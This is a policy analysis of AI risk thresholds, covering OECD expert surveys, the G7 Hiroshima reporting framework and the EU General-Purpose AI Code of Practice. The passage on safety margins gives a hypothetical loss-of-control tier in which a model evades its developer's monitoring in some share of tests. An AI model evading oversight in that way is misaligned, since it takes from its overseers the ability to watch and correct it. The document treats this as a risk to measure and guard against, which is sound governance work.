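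The disagreement about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds may be the most serious for alignment. If companies derived their capability thresholds from a stated level of risk, a regulator could compare two companies' thresholds by the level of harm each one represents. Without that step, the AI Office can see that two companies describe their systemic risk tiers differently but has no common measure for judging which accepts more risk. Private-sector respondents were roughly neutral on the idea, and none of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed stated such a level of risk.

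Part of this gap may come from the two meanings of "capability threshold". The survey's definition included adequate safeguards, but a participant thinking of the capability alone might reasonably object that no capability is unacceptable in itself. Schuett and colleagues warn that participants may have understood the key terms differently, and this survey statement is especially prone to this.

### What the public consultation added

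Participants in the public consultation were also divided over compute thresholds. Nineteen valued them as a way to judge systems before development and deployment, while 25 objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen warned that a fixed number soon becomes outdated, for example because developers find ways to train capable models with less computation. Twenty-six participants took the most common position, that compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold. Only three thought compute thresholds sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them.

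Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on how a system is deployed and how many people it reaches. This is relevant to the EU, where a model's reach is part of the legal definition of systemic risk. A capability threshold can't capture reach, because a model's abilities don't depend on how many users it has. Thirteen participants discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, but some doubted that these were practical. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

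### The aviation comparison

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI specialists and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office took part in the discussion, which happened while independent experts were still drafting the Code.

Aviation shows what a precise risk threshold can look like. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year and just meets the US regulator's limit of 10^-9 per flight-hour would have a catastrophic failure about once every 20 years. (The OECD's web page gives the limit as "1 x 109", because the exponent lost its formatting and its minus sign.)

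Even in aviation, nobody can confirm such a low rate by observation alone, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead estimate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures can combine. AI developers have no comparable parts list for a model and no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. A limit per query would treat a request for a recipe the same as a request for help with a virus, while a limit per year would depend on how many people use the model and for what.

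The panel's participants disagreed about whether AI is too new and too general for such a figure. Some cited nuclear power as a precedent, but it is a better argument for starting work on a number than for adopting one now. The surveyed experts gave moderate support to borrowing from other industries, and somewhat stronger support (0.82) to the warning that those industries' thresholds might not apply to AI.

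Participants also raised the difficulty of translating a limit on risk into a limit on capabilities. They thought this difficulty could affect whether thresholds are valid, and that uncertainty about how to model risks had led to different approaches.

The panel also noticed that developers often set thresholds for the same three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and AI systems that act autonomously. This makes alignment easier, but some participants warned against groupthink. People prioritize different risks depending on their expertise and influence, so developers should regularly reassess the three areas against a wider range of possible harms. Participants also cautioned against applying one standard of proof to all three, because cybercrime is well documented and risks from autonomous AI are newer.

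The warning matters particularly for the EU, whose definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. These harms fit poorly into the three areas that companies usually cover. If regulators all adopted the companies' list, their rules would be more consistent but would leave out risks that the AI Act covers. Any threshold also involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and participants pointed out that a precise probability can hide that judgement.

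### No common threshold so far

As of early December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have proposed any numerical threshold for AI risk or any common qualitative one. Schuett and colleagues published the survey results in August 2025, a month after the Code came out, and did not recommend a threshold level. They called for more work on threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm), how to set up stakeholder panels, and verification by accredited outsiders.

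The OECD's later work has centred on voluntary reporting, in which companies describe their own practices. The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* included a question about how an organisation defines or classifies risks such as "unreasonable risks", with the answer left up to the organisation. The OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version in May 2026, partly to attract smaller companies. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a staff analysis of the first 31 reports under that version, lists the seven themes that companies report on, including identifying and managing risks. However, the OECD does not set a level of risk that a company must stay below.

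OECD representatives have also joined discussions that others organised. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks. The non-profit had helped launch a campaign for enforceable red lines in September 2025. Attending such a meeting does not commit the OECD to the campaign's aims.

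There is a reasonable case for the OECD's caution. Its own survey found no agreement on how to derive a numerical threshold, and a figure set without good evidence might lend false authority to companies' existing practices. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026, three outside researchers argue that the probability and severity of many AI risks are still hard to estimate. For instance, we may know that a model can help with certain cyber tasks without knowing how much it will increase the number of attacks across an economy. They suggest that governments also make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread.

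Resilience would reduce the damage from a bad decision, but companies still have to decide which models to release. Until governments agree on a limit, each company will use its own, which is the arrangement that experts in the OECD's survey liked least. Even without a common number, governments could agree on who verifies that a model has exceeded a threshold and which public body the company must then tell. Both ideas had more support in the survey than numerical thresholds did.

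## The G7 Code of Conduct and the OECD's reporting framework

The OECD uses its reporting framework to ask companies how they already manage risk, and it publishes their answers. The questions come from the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The OECD's threshold survey was addressed to experts and covered the limits they would accept.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on organisations to:

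1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, and where appropriate incidents and misuse, after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
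6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, disease and poor education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

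The first action has the most in common with the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. It lists seven kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, threats to democratic values and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The list is broader than the three areas most developers set thresholds for, and closer to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. However, the G7 uses the term "systemic risks" without defining it, so a company that reports on them to the OECD may not mean the risks that the Act covers.

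Under the same action, testing should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". The G7 does not explain what makes a risk unreasonable. It also does not ask companies to set thresholds, whereas the Seoul commitments later did. The G7 accepts that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to the eleven actions, which leaves each government free to decide how well companies must perform them.

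### From the pilot to the first reports

A company could endorse such a list and do nothing more. In the document, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring what organisations did, in consultation with the OECD and others. The OECD was an obvious choice because the eleven actions build on its AI principles and the G7 has no permanent staff. In 2024, G7 members renewed the promise in their Trento Declaration, and the Italian presidency called on the OECD to design the monitoring.

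Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The UK government said the next step was to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes and remove duplication where possible.

The framework, which had 39 questions in seven sections, opened in February 2025. The OECD announced that thirteen companies had pledged to complete it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

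Sources give different counts of the first reports, mainly because more kept arriving. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives 19 for the first batch, in April 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's analysis that September, covered 20. There were 24 by late November and 25 by the end of the year. The OECD's current web page on the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number analysed as 25, but that seems to be the year's total. The correct figure is 20. The pilot also had 20 organisations, but this is a coincidence.

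### Large and small developers

Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of ten findings. Smaller developers focused on specific risks and shared information directly in client contracts, as MLex reported in *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

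Some of this difference comes from the companies' roles. A small firm that builds a product on another company's model may know little about how that model was trained or tested, so it has less to report about systemic risk.

Large companies did not always give more informative answers than smaller ones. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports available by late November. It found that some developers of foundation models relied heavily on their own published policies and were vague about how these work in practice. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but wrote little about governance. The review comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

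The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about a single model. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and few gave figures such as error rates.

The questions were part of the problem. The OECD (2025) published them online in a sample report for an invented company, with dummy text for most of the answers. One item covers risk metrics and their caveats, channels for reporting incidents, and rewards for people who disclose flaws. A company could write three paragraphs about its rewards programme and barely mention its metrics.

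### What changed in 2026

Before launching version 2.0 of its reporting framework in May 2026, the OECD piloted it with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-box answers with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they describe it. The new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, build applications or deploy systems, and lets each focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, and companies can refer to tools listed in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them.

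These changes answer many of the complaints about the first round. They also open the scheme to organisations far from frontier AI. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the list, but Anthropic and Google, which both reported in the first round, were not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so they may have reported since. But a voluntary scheme can grow while losing some of the few companies whose models pose the risks the EU Code addresses.

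Other developers can't take part because organisations must be based in an eligible country. When Bogen and colleagues wrote, the United Arab Emirates was not eligible, so the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati developer, could sign the Seoul commitments but not report to the OECD.

### How common questions could bring the rules closer

The OECD hopes that companies will reuse their evidence under several regimes, and that public answers will spread good practice. Its science director, Jerry Sheehan, argued in a press release on the 2025 analysis that common reference points could reduce regulatory fragmentation (OECD, 2025).

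Some evidence suggests that companies can reuse their work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), a blog post by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The comparison found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that the AI Act and the Code also cover. Of these, 58% (about 46% of all the questions) show strong or partial alignment. Some of these matches are only partial, so a company could copy its answers across for fewer questions than that.

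The influence seems to run mainly from EU law to the OECD reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance. This is consistent with companies doing the compulsory work first and then reusing it for the voluntary report, which would make their answers more alike without any government changing its rules.

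### One question beside the matching EU measure

The original framework's question about how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks" most closely matches Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, under which signatories decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For example, a company might tell the OECD that it sorts risks into categories and considers a biological risk unreasonable once a model gives novices meaningful help with a weapon.

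| Under Measure 4.1, the company must | It could reuse | It would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified | Its risk categories and its description of the biological threshold | Tiers for any systemic risk missing from its answer |
| Make the tiers measurable and base them at least on capabilities | The capability it named, help for novices | A way to measure "meaningful", and at least one tier that the model has not reached |
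| Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Little or nothing | Its criteria, the size of the margin, its reasons and the result for this model |

The company can reuse its description of the risk but has to add most of the detail about its decision. The OECD would publish the company's original answer without objection, whereas the AI Office could ask why the company chose that tier and how it knows that the model falls below it.

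The OECD also asks how a company has built AI risk management into its governance, and a company might reply that a safety committee reports to the board. Measure 8.1 of the Code requires the company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for doing so. The company could reuse its organisation chart, but it would have to show who holds each responsibility and, under Measure 8.2, that they have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

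### Similar steps, different decisions

The case for common reporting rests partly on earlier OECD research. *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) compared several risk-management frameworks and concluded that they follow similar and sometimes functionally equivalent steps: define the scope and criteria, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole process. If this is right, a company that has followed one framework has already done much of the work for another.

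Two companies can take the same steps and reach different decisions. Suppose two developers test whether amateurs can complete a dangerous laboratory task, and in both tests a model raises the success rate from 10% to 16%. One developer delays the release because it has decided that an increase of five percentage points is unacceptable, while the other goes ahead because it has decided to act only if the rate doubles. Both have defined their criteria, assessed the risk and followed their governance procedures.

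Companies can also make different choices before they have a result to judge. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

The last of these choices can greatly affect what testing finds. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 300 independent attempts, a developer that stops after 100 attempts has about a 72% chance of seeing no failures, while one that runs 1,000 has about a 4% chance. Both could truthfully report that they tested the model before release.

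The OECD's finding supports sharing evidence and vocabulary, but not treating different companies' conclusions as equivalent. To compare them, a regulator would also need each company's criterion, number of attempts and reason for stopping. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them, and the OECD's questionnaire could be a convenient place to use it.

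### Unverified answers and no pass mark

The OECD does not check whether companies' answers are true. Companies attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat confirms only that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. A company that reported doing very little testing could apparently get the same listing as one that tested for months.

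The OECD can delist a company that knowingly gives incorrect information or acts inconsistently with its report. But the secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, so it would probably depend on a journalist, researcher or regulator to discover the problem.

Supporters reply that reports have to be comparable before anyone can judge them, and that judging them too early would drive companies away. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an OECD blog post, draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations and a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at the meeting, several participants strongly objected that rankings could discourage participation and reward companies for looking good. This is a fair concern, because a company that admits a weakness would score lower than one that hides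 it. But as Bogen and colleagues note, companies also have an interest in avoiding comparisons that expose gaps in their practices.

Version 2.0 does show the benefit of more comparable reports. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that submitted reports between June and September build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. The six that described no specific practice for identifying these risks would have been hard to count from the free text of the first round. However, all these counts are based on what the organisations say they do.

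Comparability helps, as supporters say, but it is a poor reason to delay verification. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and what the auditor found. This would not require a ranking or a pass mark, and a company with no audit could still take part by saying it had none.

The EU's AI Office could do some checking by comparing a company's public answers with its internal records. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. It has no such power over companies that don't offer their models in the EU, and for them the OECD report may be the only account available.

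## How the EU Code of Practice draws on international practice

The experts who wrote the EU Code had a legal reason to look beyond Europe, because under Article 56(1) of the AI Act the AI Office encourages codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The Act does not define these approaches or set a test for whether a code has taken enough account of them. The Digital Omnibus did not add a test in July 2026. The new Article 56(6), in the text from the Council of the EU, requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, but not how well it fits with practice elsewhere. Article 56(1) therefore mattered most during drafting, and the experts' successive drafts are the best evidence of what it achieved.

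### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission appointed experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They produced drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to a guide by the law firm Freshfields, *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They finished the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's target date of 2 May.

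International bodies could follow the drafting from the beginning. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft by Laura Caroli of CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes an opening meeting in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants. The organisers invited the OECD, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and other countries' AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) as observers. Observers could comment, but the chairs decided the wording.

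Some of the international influence on the Code came through individuals. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the OECD's consultation on thresholds, chaired the Code's working group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper that participants in that consultation recommended most often, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on governance. The Code and the OECD's threshold work share ideas partly because the same people influenced both, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an international consensus than it might seem.

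The first draft also borrowed from the Seoul commitments. Caroli quotes a provision for tiers of severity, including one at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". Companies at Seoul had used almost the same words six months earlier when they promised to name thresholds. In the final text, companies instead define tiers based on capabilities and decide separately whether the risk is acceptable. This largely avoids the ambiguity that Schuett and colleagues found in the term "capability threshold". When a model reaches a tier, normally because of what it can do, the company applies the safeguards it has planned for that tier, so reaching a tier is not in itself an emergency.

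The chairs set out their working principles at the start of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). A comparison with the final text shows what they kept, weakened and dropped:

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
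| Number of commitments | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| International approaches | A general drafting principle, which mentions standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setters | The same principle | No general principle, but Article 56(1) is a basis for the list of risks that every signatory must assess |
| Key performance indicators | Preliminary examples | None | None |
| Alternatives that are at least as safe | "we should support their wider adoption" | The same wording | They merit "consideration for wider adoption" |
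| Relation to harmonised standards | The Code may be a "bridge" until standards exist | The same idea | No such recital |

The general principle was an instruction the chairs gave themselves, and they no longer needed it once they had finished, so its loss matters less than it appears to. The Code's one explicit use of Article 56(1) is still important, because the list of compulsory risks determines much of what companies have to test.

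Dropping the performance indicators had a larger practical effect. A fixed European list would have given the AI Office a clear standard, but it would also have given companies another set of measurements to run. Without the list, a company can more easily reuse tests it designed for its own framework or for another government, though the AI Office has to judge each company's tests individually.

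The absence of the "bridge" recital has little legal effect, because Articles 53 and 55 still let providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available. But the chairs no longer tell signatories to expect updates that would ease the move from the code to a standard.

### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

The final Code has 40 measures, by the count of EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Of these, 32 are in the Safety and Security chapter. In the copy of the text kept by Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, a company with a new model goes through the following steps:

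1. It writes a framework that explains how it will judge whether risks are acceptable and what safeguards each systemic risk tier will require (Measure 1.1).
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks (Measure 2.1). Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health.
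3. It analyses each risk (Measures 3.1 to 3.5). It gathers background evidence such as incident data and forecasts, tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It keeps monitoring the model after release.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, allows a safety margin, and determines whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable (Measure 4.1).
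5. It proceeds only if they are (Measure 4.2). Otherwise it must act first, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release, and then repeat the assessment.
6. It explains the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report (Commitment 7).

Measure 4.2 is close to the promise companies made at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot bring its risks below their threshold. Most of what the Code adds concerns how a company decides whether to proceed.

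At least one of a company's risk tiers must be one that the model has not yet reached, so a company whose new model passes its highest tier has to define another above it. In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. This gives the AI Office some warning of what each company expects to build.

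The safety margin allows for the possibility that a model may improve after the company has assessed it, that the tests may miss some of what it can do, and that users may find ways around the safeguards. For example, a company might set its tier for loss of control at the point where a model evades the company's monitoring in 50% of a fixed set of tests. Its new model does so in 42%, but the company expects upgrades after release to add up to six percentage points, and its past tests understated models' abilities by up to five. Adding both allowances gives 53%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. A competitor that allowed only three points in total would treat the same result as below the tier. Both companies could defend their choice, because the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin.

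Measure 3.4 goes some way towards the risk thresholds the OECD has studied, because it requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. But they may give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or as a single label such as "moderate". If two companies both report "moderate", the AI Office may not know which of them accepts more risk.

In the Model Report, a company must justify its decision in detail and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the AI Office examine more than the summary scores. The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report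 first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

None of these measures requires providers to wait for the AI Office's approval before a release. In November 2026, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers objected in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

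### Where work done elsewhere can count

Companies that already follow international standards or work with foreign testing bodies would like the AI Office to count that work towards compliance with the Code. Several provisions in the Safety and Security chapter allow this, but none of them requires the AI Office to accept a company's conclusion.

One way the Code can draw on international practice is through international standards. In a recital, signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on" such standards to the extent that the standards cover the chapter. This is the signatories' own statement, and the AI Office can still find that a standard covers less than a company believes. The Commission has already reached a similar view in a related area. Its *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management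 systems, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard. A frontier developer could use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of orderly management, but it would still have to show that its model's risks are acceptable.

Measure 2.1 is firmer, but only for companies. When they identify risks, signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the network and the network then published evidence of a new kind of risk, every signatory would have to consider it, though a company could still conclude that its own model did not pose the risk. The AI Office does not have to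 endorse anyone, but it could also endorse the OECD without changing the Code.

Under another recital, a provider's alternative method "should be recognised" as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it achieves equal or better safety and is more efficient. The recital does not specify who must recognise the innovation or how soon. A company could cite it to argue for a method developed under another country's rules, but could not insist that the method be recognised.

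The rules on security are more definite. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in its Model Report. The report must also cover how far the signatory's security aligns with relevant international standards or other guidance, and here the Code mentions an American document, the RAND institute's report on securing model weights. A company that built its security around RAND's levels would have a good basis for its explanation to the AI Office.

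Foreign bodies can also contribute to testing. Signatories generally have to involve external evaluators, who need expertise, secure systems and independence from the company but do not have to be European. An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute could therefore meet the requirement if the institute had enough access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

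International practice may enter the Code most broadly through the requirement that signatories use evaluations and risk models that are at least "state of the art". The Code defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond current best practice, and sets no geographical limit. If researchers in Singapore or California develop a clearly better test for dangerous capabilities, signatories will eventually have to match it, even if nobody amends the Code. International practice can reach companies fastest this way, but this is also where companies have the least certainty, because they and the AI Office may disagree about whether a new method is already the state of the art.

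### What remains European

The Code differs most from the international instruments in its treatment of copyright. The Seoul commitments do not cover it, and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct mentions intellectual property only in general terms. The EU Code gives copyright a separate chapter with five measures. Among other things, signatories must not get around paywalls when they collect training data from the web, must avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent large-scale infringers, and must offer rightsholders a way to complain.

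The copyright chapter rests on a 2019 EU directive that allows text and data mining of works to which the miner has lawful access, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. Signatories therefore have to detect and respect these reservations. A company can do all this and still infringe copyright, because following the chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law.

Even here, the drafters used an international tool. Signatories' web crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a global standards body, maintains the protocol. A developer can program its crawlers to follow robots.txt worldwide, but it needs European legal advice to know what else counts as a valid reservation of rights.

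The reports to the AI Office are also specific to the EU. Seoul signatories mainly promised to publish information, and they may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. Under the Code, companies give the AI Office their full framework and Model Report, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So a company could satisfy the AI Office with a document that other governments never see.

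The one exception to full disclosure is that a company may redact a Model Report where national security laws that apply to it require this. A US developer that tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with government help might have to withhold the results from the AI Office. The US government would then have stronger evidence than the EU about whether the model is dangerous.

Of the Code's four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation fits least well with companies' existing thresholds. The other three roughly match the areas that the OECD's panel found developers usually cover. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The G7 also lists threats to democratic values among the risks that organisations should address,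 so the concern is not only European, but the Code and the G7 differ in what companies have to do about it.

Measure 4.1 allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks that a company identifies itself. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, so a signatory has to define a measurable tier for it, based at least partly on capabilities. The signatory could measure how far a model shifts people's opinions over a long conversation, but a modest effect could matter a great deal in a product with 500 million users and very little in one with 5,000. Companies may add other measures to their tiers, and for manipulation they should probably include the number of users.

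### Who has signed, and why some refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's main web page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies that had signed all of it. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other 13 are mostly smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias, and many of them may never build a model with systemic risk. A 22nd company, xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

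The number of signatories may have fallen. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 in February. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the newsletter may have counted differently, and the Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear on its list.

Of the sixteen organisations that first signed the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the whole Code and xAI has signed part of it. The other seven are G42, Inflection, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of these may not offer a model in the EU that would make signing worthwhile, but Meta has a large European business.

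Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Later that month, xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

The complaint about uncertainty has some basis, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but a company that refuses to sign has even less certainty. The European Commission warns in its *General FAQ* on signing the Code that non-signatories may face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company that leaves out a chapter, as xAI has done, loses the benefits of signing for that part of the law.

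On scope, Meta is right that the Code is much more detailed than the Act. Article 55 does not mention forecasts of future tiers or random samples of test outputs. The chairs reply, in a statement that Zacherl reproduces, that the safety chapter is a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with the Act. A company that finds a measure excessive can decline to sign and meet the legal duty by other means.

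This freedom is limited in practice, because the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. Meta may therefore have to compare its measures with the Code even though it refused to sign it. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, seem to confirm this. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, so he has a commercial interest in the subject but also direct experience of it.

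Signing the Code leaves open what compliance looks like in practice. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI, a full signatory, published an outline of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such accounts help outsiders compare companies, but each company chooses what to include.

### Keeping the Code up to date

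Companies such as Anthropic revise their frameworks far more often than the EU is likely to revise the Code. The AI Office can keep up in several ways, the quickest of which do not involve changing the Code's text.

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which began work in February 2026 and is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how companies could improve their risk assessments by analysing how their models are used after release. The meeting also covered what the Code requires companies to disclose about their web crawlers, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

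The most important topic for consistency was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk because a competitor has already released something comparable or worse. The safety chapter has no such explicit exception. The AI Office told signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This guidance does not forbid the clauses, but it signals that the AI Office is likely to object if a company relies on one routinely. It also shows that the Taskforce can address a conflict between the Code and company practice within months. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, do not take part in these discussions as signatories, and the discussions do not commit any government outside the EU.

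The AI Office can also issue guidance, which has force because signatories accept in the Code that they will interpret the safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office could, for example, explain what makes a tier "measurable", and signatories would have to take the explanation seriously without signing anything new. Commission studies can also bring in outside experience, although they do not have the status of official guidance. In October 2026, the European Commission published a study on how to interpret the Code's rules on internal responsibility for risk. Its recommendations draw on the text and purpose of those rules and on best practice in other safety-critical industries.

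The AI Office has promised to review the text of the Code at least every two years, which would put the first review no later than July 2027. The European Commission will then invite signatories to sign the updated version. In addition to regular reviews, the chairs had recommended emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The need for new signatures makes such updates difficult, because a company cannot be taken to have agreed to a text it has not seen. If some companies sign a new version and others do not, the AI Office may have to supervise them under different texts, at least for a time.

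The need for signatures also protects companies from sudden changes and gives them some bargaining power. If an update added a demanding rule that no other government had adopted, the largest developers could threaten to leave. The AI Office would have to choose between a stricter Code and one that more companies follow. It could reduce this problem by first seeking support for the rule abroad. The member states' AI Board can help, since Osborne Clarke's version of Article 66 lists cooperation with non-EU authorities and international organisations among the Board's possible tasks. The Commission is also pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

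Harmonised standards could eventually align the rules more firmly than the Code does. Under agreements between the European and international standards bodies, a European standard can adopt an international one in full. If the Commission accepted that standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, companies that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity, which the recital on international standards does not give them.

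Harmonised standards for general-purpose models are still a distant prospect. Article 40 allows the Commission to request them (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu), but the standards that the Commission describes as in development cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Even these are late. In 2024, the European standards bodies were aiming for April 2025 (Caroli, 2024). In October 2025, the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Work on standards for general-purpose models would have to start from a less mature science, so the Code will probably remain the main route to compliance for some years.

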